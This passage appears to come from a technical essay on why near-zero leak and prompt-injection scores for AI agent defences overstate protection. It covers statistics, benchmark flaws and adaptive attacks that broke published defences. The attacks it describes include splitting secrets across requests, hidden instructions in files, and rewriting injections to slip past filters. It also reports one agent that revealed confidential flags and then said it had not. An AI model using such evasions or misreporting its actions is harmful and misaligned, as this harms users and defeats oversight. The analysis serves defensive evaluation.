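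The upper bound applies to categories if each category is one trial, which fails if the defence would leak there often enough for a normal test to detect it. If the 13 categories had been a random draw from all attack categories, zero failures would mean that up to 20.6% of all categories could still leak. Adding tasks to the same 13 categories would not change that bound. Lowering it to 5% would require testing 59 categories without a leak, and lowering it to 1% would require 299.

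Even 21% is probably too reassuring, because the 13 categories were not a random draw. Tapwal and colleagues both chose the categories and designed the defence. People who do both tend to test the attacks they know about, which they probably also had in mind when designing the defence. The missing categories may therefore be harder for PRISM than a random draw would suggest, though nobody can calculate how much harder. The meaning of "all attack categories" is also unclear, since researchers might divide the same attacks into different numbers of categories.

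Another approach is to estimate how often attacks of unfamiliar kinds will appear. I. J. Good published a method for problems like this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and ecologists use it to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they have not yet seen. After *N* observations, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next one will be of a new kind is:

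n₁ / N

Here n₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If n₁ is large, there are probably many other kinds that could easily have appeared but did not.

Suppose a company has recorded 500 real attacks, including 20 kinds of attack that appear exactly once. Dividing 20 by 500 gives an estimate that 4% of future attacks will be of a new kind. If the company's defence leaks on at most 0.15% of attacks of familiar kinds but might leak on every attack of a new kind, its overall leak rate could be as high as 4.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the new kinds, so further testing on familiar ones would hardly lower this upper limit.

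The formula gives unrealistic estimates for PRISM's benchmark. Every category has at least 134 tasks, so no category appears exactly once and the estimated probability of a new kind of attack is zero. But those counts reflect how many tasks the designers included, not how often attacks occur. If we instead treat every differently worded task as its own kind, every kind appears once and the estimate is 100%.

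A log of real incidents would be a better basis for the estimate, although it would contain only the attacks that someone noticed. The estimate would also go out of date if attackers changed their methods in response to the defence. Even an accurate estimate of how often new kinds of attack appear would not show whether the defence stops them.

### Explanations that predict the same zero

Bayes' theorem gives another way to see what the score can and cannot distinguish. Let E be the hypothesis that a defence blocks every attack, and let K be the hypothesis that it blocks only attacks in the listed categories. After a zero-leak result, the odds between them are:

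P(E | zero) / P(K | zero) = [P(E) / P(K)] × [P(zero | E) / P(zero | K)]

Zero leaks is certain under both hypotheses, so the last fraction is 1 and the test does not change the odds.

The score does count against defences that would have failed. Let M be the hypothesis that the defence is mediocre and leaks in 1% of tasks in the listed categories. Such a defence would get through 2,000 independent tasks without a leak only about twice in a billion tests. Suppose someone begins by thinking that M is the most likely of the three:

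| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of zero leaks | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: blocks every attack | 10% | 100% | 25% |
| K: blocks only the listed categories | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| M: leaks in 1% of listed tasks | 60% | 0.0000002% | almost 0% |

The probability that the defence blocks everything has risen from 10% to 25%, so the test was worth running. But the whole increase comes from eliminating M. K is still three times as likely as E, and another 100,000 clean tasks in the same categories would leave E at 25%. Only a test for which E and K predict different results, such as one on a held-out category, could change that ratio.

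Real defences probably fall somewhere between E and K, blocking some unlisted kinds of attack and missing others. Even if these possibilities are added to the table, the score cannot distinguish them, because each predicts zero leaks on the listed categories. Their relative probabilities have to come from knowledge of how the defence works. If a monitor only recognises the benchmark's own texts, K should start with nearly all the probability. K should start with less for a monitor that withdraws every tool an attacker could use, even if both monitors have the same score.

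### Small rates over many attempts

A leak rate usually describes a single attempt, but an attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

PRISM's upper bound of 0.15% is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 1.5% in 10 attempts, 13.9% in 100, 77.6% in 1,000 and 95% in 2,000. The last figure follows from how the bound works, because a test with no leaks in *n* trials cannot rule out a rate that would give an attacker a 95% chance of success over the next *n* attempts. Many users have the same effect as one persistent attacker. At a rate of 0.15%, a service running a million such tasks a day would leak in about 1,500 of them.

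Real attempts are rarely independent, and measured success rates often rise more slowly than the formula predicts. In 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, an attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63.0% with 100. Narisetty and colleagues describe these as results from coding environments under adaptive attack by Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them only to a Gray Swan benchmark.

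| Attempts | Formula, with p = 4.7% | Measured | Two-group model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The last column shows a simple model that fits all three measurements closely. In this model, about 7.5% of attempts succeed against 63% of the attacker's targets, and none succeed against the other 37%. Other models would fit too, and more than 100 attempts might have succeeded against some of the 37%. But differences between targets would explain why the formula is nearly right for 10 attempts and far too high for 100. By the 100th attempt, the attacker has already succeeded against most of the easy targets and is mostly repeating attempts on the difficult ones.

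AgentCIScope has comparable data for repeated runs without an attacker. Guo and colleagues ran all 936 tasks five times on each agent and counted a task as leaking if it leaked in at least one run. This raised the leak rate by 4 to 19 percentage points across the 12 agents. The table compares four of these agents with the formula. Its last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of tasks that were clean in the first run but leaked in at least one of the next four.

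| Agent | One run | Formula, five runs | Measured, five runs | Clean at first, leaked later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 32.5% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 36.9% | 90.0% | 48.1% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 49.4% | 96.7% | 68.7% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google ADK | 79.3% | over 99.9% | 96.4% | 82% |

The formula again predicts too much, because some tasks leak nearly every time and others hardly ever do. Small differences between the agents deserve some caution, because the language model that judged the leaks disagreed with a human reviewer on 4 of 50 sampled runs. Still, the last column shows that one clean run reveals little about a particular task. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, most of the tasks that did not leak in the first run leaked later.

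Zero leaks across a whole benchmark is less affected by this problem than zero leaks on a single task. If PRISM's average leak rate per run is at most 0.15%, then at most about 0.75% of its tasks would leak at least once in five runs. This estimate applies to repeated runs of the same tasks. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts would be more likely to work than earlier ones.

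More recent system cards report both zeros and rates for repeated attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt. By the 200th attempt, it had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the rate was zero across 129 test scenarios for browser agents, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

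By the exact formula, zero successes in 129 independent trials gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the attack success rate. In an earlier Anthropic test of Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, the rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. A system with a true rate of 1.4% would get through 129 single attempts without a failure about 16% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the two tests may have used different attacks and counted attempts differently. Opus 5 may well be a large improvement, but zero successes in 129 trials would not by itself establish that.

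In a more general prompt injection test by Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. This is compatible with the zero in the browser test even if the model is equally vulnerable in both settings. If attempts were independent, a 0.13% success rate per attempt would produce 2.0% after 15 attempts, and at that rate there would be an 84% chance that 129 single attempts all failed.

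## What a benchmark counts as a leak

The upper bounds on PRISM's leak rate depend on its count of zero leaks being correct. That count comes from a scoring rule and covers only the channels the researchers watched, the tasks they wrote and the agents they chose. Different choices can give the same defence a very different score.

### Scoring rules

Suppose an office agent has read a personnel file, which records that Dana Reyes has type 1 diabetes and that her account number is 4417-0092. A user asks the agent to order lunch for a meeting. The agent writes to the caterer that Dana will need somewhere cold to keep her insulin, and that the bill should go to the account ending in 0092. Whether this message is a leak depends on the rule:

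| A message is a leak if... | Result |
|---|---|
| it contains "type 1 diabetes" or "4417-0092" | Safe |
| it contains anything shaped like a full account number | Safe |
| it contains any four digits in a row from the account number | Leak |
| a reader could work out the medical condition | Leak |

An encoded copy of the account number could pass the first three rules. The fourth rule catches more leaks, but applying it requires someone to judge what a reader could work out and whether the caterer needed to know it.

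*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much simple scoring rules miss. Its benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gives the agent 29 pieces of sensitive information, but the task requires only three. The researchers planted unique marker strings among the secrets, then compared scoring rules on 1,000 segments of recorded runs. The last column of the table, which is not in their results, shows what each rule would imply for a defence with no recorded leaks in 2,000 tasks.

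| Scoring rule | Leaks found | Clean segments wrongly flagged | Upper bound on true leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match for planted markers | 8.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Markers and patterns, such as card numbers | 18.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Markers, patterns and a language model as judge | 93.4% | 4.8% | 0.16% |

If a rule detects a share *s* of all leaks, the measured rate is *s* times the true rate (ignoring false alarms), so the upper bound on the true rate is the usual 0.15% divided by *s*. This assumes that every leak is equally likely to be detected, which overstates what simple rules can detect. Exact matching never finds a paraphrase, so no number of clean results from it can put an upper bound on the rate of paraphrased leaks.

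How much this matters depends on the kind of secret. Of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted by type, 82% were paraphrases or hints that only the judge could find, such as a remark that an account holds more than $50,000. The breakdown seems to cover only 226 leaks, although about 3,400 runs leaked. Exact matching would do better on a benchmark of passwords, because a paraphrased password is usually useless to an attacker.

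A language model judge has the opposite problem, because it can flag clean segments as leaks. If it wrongly flags 4.8% of them, it would report about 48 leaks in 1,000 segments from a perfect defence. A stricter threshold for what counts as a match reduces false alarms but makes the judge miss more leaks. When El Yagoubi and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.60 to 0.85, false alarms fell from 12.4% to 1.2%, while missed leaks rose from 2.8% to 21.3%. These figures can't be exact, since they come from 100 clean and 100 leaking segments, but the trade-off is clear.

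Rules that inspect one message at a time can also miss a secret that an agent sends in pieces. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise web pages containing hidden instructions to send a secret to the attacker's server. In half of the 480 runs, the instructions were to send the whole secret at once, and in the other half, to send it as four fragments in separate requests.

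The researchers measured how often sensitive data appeared in the first request. Splitting the secret lowered this measure from 96.7% to 26.3%, but the agent still contacted the attacker's server in about 77% of the split runs, compared with 99% of the runs without splitting. Some of the split runs may have delivered only part of the secret, so the split attack fully succeeded in at most about 77% of them. Even so, someone who looked only at the first-request measure would greatly overestimate how much safer the agent had become.

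Under the published definition, a single fragment counts as sensitive data, so the measure should have fallen much less. The check seems to have missed most of the fragments. They were only four characters long, and Lan and colleagues point out that such fragments can look like routine technical data.

### Channels

In 95% of the successful attacks in that study, the final answer was harmless. The user received an ordinary summary of the page while a web request sent out the secret. A benchmark that checked only final answers would have scored nearly all of these runs as safe.

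El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish seven channels where leaks can occur: final answers, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs, and saved files. Even this list omits the timing of replies. They tested three channels at scale with five models. They ran each scenario both with a single agent and with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

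| Channel | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, two agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Any of the three channels, two agents | 68.9% |

Two agents are safer than one when judged by final answers alone, but less safe when judged by all three channels. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the final answer was clean but a secret appeared in a message or in memory. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this figure as the share of violations that an audit of final answers would miss, but it is a share of all runs. Such an audit would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked somewhere.

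El Yagoubi and colleagues count messages between agents as leaks because they apply data minimisation, under which each part of a system should receive only the information it needs. They add that companies often log these messages, so an intruder might find them later. Others might not call such a message a leak if both agents run on one company's servers, since outsiders may never see it. The standard is reasonable for a hospital, but a reader who cares only about outsiders should not treat 68.8% as the rate at which secrets escaped.

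Final answers are also a poor measure of what reaches outsiders. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unnecessary sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, but their final answers almost never leaked any.

A defence can therefore nearly eliminate leaks in one channel without reducing them in another. In a set of scenarios without attackers, a filter on final answers cut the leak rate in those answers from 48% to 1%, but the rate in messages and memory stayed at 31%. When the researchers applied similar filtering to messages and memory in a separate test of 120 scenarios, the leak rate in those channels fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, partly because agents sometimes need to share private data to complete their tasks.

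Tapwal and colleagues counted leaks only in final outputs, so PRISM's zero-leak result applies only to those outputs. El Yagoubi and colleagues list AgentDojo as another benchmark that checks only final outputs, but its scoring programs can also detect a secret sent by email. However, each program checks for one particular attacker's goal, so a different disclosure during the same run would not affect the score.

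### One defence with three scores

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) tested one defence on three benchmarks and got three different results. SecureClaw keeps original secrets away from the language model. When an agent opens an invoice, for example, a gateway outside the model stores the document and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. If the agent then asks to email the invoice, a policy engine has to approve that exact request. A separate program checks the approval before retrieving and sending the document.

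One of the benchmarks was AgentDojo and another was AgentLeak. The third, Agent Security Bench, places attackers' tools among an agent's ordinary ones and counts an attack as successful if the agent calls an attacker's tool. Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw and several other defences with the same model, GPT-4o mini. The table shows attack success rates for the first two benchmarks and leak rates for AgentLeak:

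| Defence | Agent Security Bench | AgentDojo | AgentLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.65% | 31.48% | 93.95% |
| DRIFT | 87.75% | 2.38% | 72.18% |
| Faramesh | 0.00% | 22.89% | 93.95% |
| SecureClaw | 0.00% | 0.64% | 3.23% |

SecureClaw did well on all three benchmarks, but anyone who had seen only the Agent Security Bench results would have rated Faramesh just as highly. Faramesh checks each action against a policy before the agent can carry it out. It got a perfect score on Agent Security Bench, but on AgentLeak the leak rate was the same as with no defence. Checking actions doesn't remove secrets that the model has already read, and the agent can still pass them on in messages. DRIFT, which tries to isolate injected instructions, beat Faramesh on AgentDojo but barely helped on Agent Security Bench.

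SecureClaw's remaining failures also depend on how each benchmark defines a failure. SecureClaw failed in four of AgentDojo's 629 cases, each time through an action that its policy allowed. In three, the attacker had chosen the target of the action, and in the fourth, the agent changed the wrong workspace item. On AgentLeak, SecureClaw leaked in 16 of 496 attacked scenarios, 15 times in the final answer and once in a message between agents.

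Ma and Schmid attribute these 16 leaks to information that the policy allowed the system to release. The gateway's summaries deliberately include some private information because the agent needs it to plan. AgentLeak counts all 16 as leaks because it applies its own list of what each task requires. The count might have been zero if a leak were defined as a release that the policy forbids. This score covers only final answers, messages and shared memory, not what the agent sent to tools or wrote in logs.

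In a small experiment, Ma and Schmid switched off parts of SecureClaw and counted how many of 24 attacked scenarios leaked through messages between agents. None leaked with the whole system running, and five leaked without the reference numbers. The count was also zero without the checks on actions, because it was not designed to detect that the agent could then send emails or move money without approval.

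### Tasks

The choice of tasks matters even when nobody is attacking the agent. In 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea jointly tested three agents on 12 routine tasks, such as arranging meetings and answering customers. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes one task in which an agent arranges a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the last meeting. The notes from the last meeting also mention that the user's company might sue the other company, and the agent should share this only with the user's colleagues.

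Each institute wrote six of the 12 tasks, built its own test system and ran every task ten times with each model. A fourth model judged the runs against yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety. It could read the agent's tool calls and messages as well as the agent's own account of what it had done. In one refund task, the agent told a customer about confidential risk flags on the customer's account, then reported that it had not revealed them.

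No agent was fully correct and fully safe throughout. The share of runs that met every criterion was between 15.0% and 58.3%, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the test system. The best agent for safety, which the institutes call Model B, had these results:

| Test system | Fully safe runs, Singapore's tasks | Fully safe runs, Korea's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | 60 of 60 | 33 of 55 |
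| Korea's | 59 of 60 | 27 of 51 |

(Totals below 60 leave out runs that reached a limit or gave the judge no safety criterion to assess.)

If Singapore had tested Model B only on its own six tasks, it would have reported no unsafe runs, with an upper bound of 4.9% on the unsafe rate. In the same test system, 40% of Model B's runs on Korea's tasks were unsafe. Neither set contained an attack, so the difference came from the tasks themselves. Several of Korea's tasks involve using internal material in public documents. One involves copying settings from a private code repository to a public one when the files contain passwords and access keys. Models A and B met every correctness criterion on that task, but no more than 10% of any model's runs were fully safe.

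Baek and colleagues also checked whether agents seemed safe only because they had failed to complete their tasks. An agent that never sends an email can't put a secret in it, so the judge marked criteria about the email as not applicable. In Korea's test system, the judge marked 19.1% of Model C's safety criteria on Korea's tasks this way. It marked none of Model B's this way on Singapore's tasks in Singapore's system, so Model B's 60 safe runs weren't safe merely because it left work unfinished.

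Testing on several benchmarks helps, but it can still miss leaks that involve more than one part of a system. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) compared 13 benchmarks in *Agents That Know Too Much* and concluded that each tests a single "surface", their term for a place where an agent handles data, such as a database, a document collection or its memory. This conclusion is a little too strong, because their own table lists two surfaces for some benchmarks. A system could pass a database test and a memory test yet still leak a salary by reading it from a database, saving it to memory and later sending it to another agent. Each step might look acceptable alone, and none of the 13 benchmarks follows data across all these surfaces under one privacy policy.

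### Zeros without protection

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a monitor that checks each tool call, on an agent that used the small model Qwen2.5-7B. On a sample of tasks from AgentDojo's Workspace environment, the attack success rate was 0.0% in all three runs with Progent, and it was also 0.0% without Progent. Because no attacks succeeded without Progent, the result doesn't show how much protection Progent provides, if any.

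| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |

The evidence that Progent works comes from Banking and Slack, where its scores were not zero. In Workspace, it halved the number of completed tasks without measurably improving security.

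Narisetty and colleagues checked whether broken software explained the undefended agent's zero-leak result. In a typical run, the injected instructions reached the agent, which ignored them and answered the user's question about appointments. When the researchers asked the agent directly to carry out the six attack goals, it achieved three. The researchers suggest that small models tend to resist injections when the user has only asked them to read and summarise something.

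Lan and colleagues' results make that explanation doubtful. They also used Qwen2.5-7B, and their user also asked only for a summary, but the agent contacted the attacker's server in 88% of runs. Their attack was probably easier. The secret was already in the text the model was reading, and sending it whole took one web request, whereas Narisetty and colleagues' Workspace attack required the agent to find a code, email it and delete the original message. The zero in Workspace therefore depended on the combination of model, task and attack, not on the model alone.

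A defence can also reach zero by preventing the agent from doing much at all. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found this on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks to which they added attacks. A detector that screens for injected instructions cut the attack success rate to 0.00%, but the agent then completed only 6.90% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 51.73% without the detector. On AgentDojo, the same detector let 7.95% of attacks succeed.

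The detector also scored 0.00% on the stronger set of attacks in InjecAgent, another benchmark. InjecAgent does not measure task completion, so this result doesn't show whether the agent remained useful. The undefended agent's attack success rate was only 3.80%, so there was little to prevent.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Some scores reflect mistakes in the benchmark's design. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Agent Security Bench adds the attackers' tools to the tools an agent will use at each step, even if the agent did not select them. Calling one of these tools counts as a successful attack, so the benchmark itself causes many of the successes it records. When they let an undefended GPT-4o agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%.

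This may change what the zeros for SecureClaw and Faramesh mean. If Ma and Schmid's version of the benchmark adds tools in the same way, many of the attacks that the two defences blocked might have failed anyway if the agent had chosen its own tools. The zeros would still be correct counts, but the drop from 91.65% would overstate how much danger the defences removed.

The same benchmark can also make a defence look worse than it is. It counts any call to an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even if the tool is harmless. Bhagwatkar and colleagues say this is why their Sanitizer, which scored zero on AgentDojo, still had an attack success rate of 16.33% on Agent Security Bench. With some of these tools, the Sanitizer had nothing suspicious to remove.

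The benchmark's measure of usefulness is also unreliable. It checks whether the agent called the expected tools, in any order, and the tools return fixed answers whatever input the agent gives them. One model got a perfect score by calling every available tool at every step. SecureClaw's usefulness score of 88.90% on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the agent did its work properly.

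The faults that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found in AgentDojo mostly affect the measure of completed tasks. Some injections replace information that the agent needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill it has to pay, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack. Some checks are also too strict. In one Slack task, the agent must send a summary to a colleague, and it fails if the colleague receives two messages. Fixing such problems raised the share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o agent completed under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%. These corrections could change how defences compare in the amount of useful work they preserve, even if every attack success rate stayed the same.

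A test can also happen to use attacks that a particular defence blocks. Lan and colleagues report that no data reached the attacker in 30 runs with a filter that blocks suspicious web addresses, including any with "collect" in the path. The attack requests they describe use an address containing that word. Real attackers choose their own addresses, so this result is poor evidence that the filter would stop them.

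Bhagwatkar and colleagues released corrected versions of AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. They recommend the revised AgentDojo for future work but advise against relying on results from InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench in security evaluations.

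## What happened to near-zero scores when the attacks changed

Bhagwatkar and colleagues not only repaired benchmarks but also attacked their own defence with methods the benchmarks lacked, and it no longer scored zero. Other researchers have run similar tests on more than a dozen defences. Most of those that depend on a model to recognise or resist an attack did much worse than before. Scores have changed less so far for defences that enforce fixed rules, but fewer people have tried to break these defences.

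### The Sanitizer's zero

The Sanitizer is one half of the full defence. The other half, the Minimizer, is a language model that removes private details from a tool call if the user's task doesn't require them. The Minimizer alone let 18.15% of AgentDojo attacks succeed. Adding it to the Sanitizer lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 58%, so the Sanitizer does best on its own. With GPT-4o as the agent, it had these attack success rates:

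| Benchmark | No defence | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.69% | 0.00% |
| τ-bench | 56.09% | 0.00% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.30% | 0.30% |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 3.80% | 0.00% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.75% | 16.33% |

The researchers attribute the 16.33% to that benchmark's habit of counting calls to harmless tools as successful attacks.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also argued that the Sanitizer blocks unseen attacks. To check that it had not memorised AgentDojo, they swapped in older language models whose training data ended before the benchmark's release in June 2024. The attack success rate stayed close to zero. This is good evidence against memorisation, but an attack can be missing from a model's training data and still closely resemble attacks that are in it. They also write that many existing injections are easy to spot from their formatting, such as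 special tags.

Their three-stage test used attacks that are harder to spot. It ran in AgentDojo's Slack environment and moved to the next stage only when the previous one had failed. The first stage used an existing AgentDojo template, and the second used seven new templates, also fixed in advance, that rely on deception instead of open commands. In the third, a language model that knew about the defence rewrote the attack over ten rounds, using feedback from earlier attempts. The researchers ran the same test on PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find injected instructions and then removes them. PromptArmor's published attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0.47%.

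| Stage | Added successes, PromptArmor | Added successes, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing template | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Seven new templates | 64.0 | 12.5 |
| Adaptive rewriting | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Total | 75.5 | 30.0 |

(The researchers give the totals as percentages but describe the stage figures as numbers of attacks. If all of them are counts out of Slack's 105 cases, the totals are 71.9% and 28.6%.)

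Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that only the adaptive stage had more than a trivial effect on the Sanitizer. Their own figures suggest otherwise, since the seven fixed templates account for over 40% of its failures. An attacker could therefore break the zero without adapting to the Sanitizer's responses, just by using a kind of attack that AgentDojo doesn't contain. (The people who wrote the templates had also built the Sanitizer, so they may have had a good idea of what it would miss.)

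If no attack succeeded in Slack's 105 cases, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.8%. The new templates, which came from a different source, succeeded at more than four times that rate.

The Sanitizer still stopped about 70% of the attacks, and ten rounds of adaptive rewriting broke only about a fifth of the cases that had survived the earlier stages. It is a useful defence and was clearly better than PromptArmor in this test, but the original scores of 0.00% and 0.47% were almost no guide to the size of the gap between them.

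Hiding an attack in an unfamiliar place can also weaken a defence. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 40 long tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal. The attacks are instructions hidden in file names, configuration files, program output and other places that an agent reads while working. On a subset of especially successful attacks, the attack success rate was 58.2% without a defence and about 44% with classifiers designed to screen chat messages. Stricter instructions in the agent's prompt lowered it to 14.3%. But the attacks were again fixed in advance, and prompt-based defences have done very badly against attackers who adapt.

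### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The largest body of evidence about such attackers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. For most of the 12, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it worked, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to improve the next proposal. The researchers used four versions of this loop:

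- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding it for successful attempts.
- Search attacks ask a language model to rewrite the best attempts so far, without retraining it.
- Human attackers write and revise the text themselves. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

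For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited a fault in the scoring.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
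|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted and which is not | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 0.95% | 95% |

(MELON's 0.95% is a published result for GPT-4o that Bhagwatkar and colleagues list. Nasr and colleagues attacked it on Llama 3.3 70B, so the two figures are less comparable than those in the other rows.)

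The remaining defences did little better. Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, which screen for injections, each let through more than 90% of attacks. Attacks succeeded in every tested case against StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, and Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Against RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt, reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time and gradient-based attacks 96%. Attacks always evaded Data Sentinel, which tests incoming text with a hidden task.

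MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing about its second run. The search attack succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge and 95% with it, so keeping the design secret protected at most about a fifth of the cases.

Human attackers did best. On a subset of scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, the fixed attack never succeeded, the search attack succeeded in 69%, and the human participants succeeded in 100%. The 100% means that at least one participant succeeded in each scenario, not that a typical participant could break every defence.

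PIGuard, another filter, had the lowest attack success rate of the 12, at 71%. The search attack against it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Outsiders would rarely have that score, so 71% may overstate the risk from an ordinary attacker.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested PIGuard against an attacker with much less information. A language model wrote each injection and had six rounds to improve it. Its only feedback was how many times the injection had succeeded, and it wasn't told which defence the agent used. Each injection had to work across several user requests, because a real attacker rarely knows what the user will ask. The tests covered 389 cases in AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel environments.

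With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard's attack success rate rose from 0.0% against the fixed template to 28.0% against the rewritten attacks. The rate reached 26.0% after two rounds and only 30.8% after twelve. Giving the attacker PIGuard's internal scores lowered the rate to 23.4%, because the attacker concentrated on evading the filter and produced text that was less persuasive to the agent. Access to the scores alone therefore can't explain the gap between 28% and 71%, which probably also reflects differences in the models and the search methods.

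The increase also depended on the agent's own model. With the same filter, the attack success rate rose from zero to 8.2% for the stronger model DeepSeek-v4-Pro and to 0.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But rewritten attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 1.8% of the time even without a defence, so its low rate is mostly due to the model rather than the filter.

PIGuard scores each sentence by how much it looks like an injected instruction. The rewritten attacks could avoid a high score by resembling ordinary data, such as the contents of a bill. This worked best when the user had asked the agent to follow instructions found in the content, for instance to complete everything on a to-do list. In those cases, 54.2% of attacks got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the whole action. The 54.2% figure is imprecise because AgentDojo has only four such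 tasks in these environments, which give 24 cases. Because these tasks are so few, an average over AgentDojo could make a filter look safer than it would be for users who delegate more.

### Why training on known attacks did not carry over

Many of the broken defences were trained on examples of attacks. Their developers hoped that enough varied examples would teach a model to resist attacks in general, much as an image classifier trained on many photographs of dogs can recognise a new dog.

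The difficulty is that training and attacking optimise different quantities. Let θ stand for everything that training can adjust, and let ℓ(θ, *a*) be a loss that is high when attack *a* succeeds. Training on a fixed list B of attacks makes the average loss small:

minimise over θ: (1/|B|) Σ ℓ(θ, *a*), summed over *a* in B

The attacker then looks for the worst case among all attacks in a much larger class A:

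maximise over *a* in A: ℓ(θ, *a*)

A small average over B puts no upper limit on the maximum over A. Training can lower the average by using any feature that separates the listed attacks from ordinary text, including a tag or phrase that an attacker can easily leave out. This is less of a problem for the dog classifier, because the new dogs it sees aren't selected to fool it.

The results fit the explanation that the defences blocked particular texts without removing the underlying weakness. Nasr and colleagues report that most of their reinforcement learning attacks on models defended by training worked by impersonating system-level messages, so the training had left a whole kind of attack open. For prompt-based defences, they found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it.

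Training may carry over poorly even when the attack template stays the same and only the tasks and attackers' goals change. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 new tasks involving shopping, software repositories and daily life. An agent can't plan these tasks fully in advance, and it has to follow some helpful instructions from third parties, such as a website's request to log in. *AgentDyn* paired the tasks with attackers' goals to make 560 cases and used AgentDojo's important-message template. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo but 9.0% of the time on the new tasks. Nobody had adapted the attack to MetaSecAlign, so this rise came from the new tasks and goals.

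Research on image classifiers has a similar history. Attacks on these classifiers use adversarial examples, which are images altered, often only slightly, so that the classifier mislabels them. Ma and colleagues recount that many defences seemed robust against fixed attacks until Athalye and colleagues adapted the attacks to them in 2018. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences whose developers had already run their own adaptive tests. Training on alterations computed in advance also failed. According to Nasr and colleagues, meaningful robustness came only from searching for the most damaging alteration during training, and it extended only to the kinds of alteration the search covered.

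In the notation above, that method minimises the maximum loss instead of the average. It needs a reliable way to find the maximum, which is hard for text because there are so many possible wordings and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable for this reason. A developer could instead retrain a filter on the attacks AutoDojo finds, but Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could then run the same search against the retrained filter.

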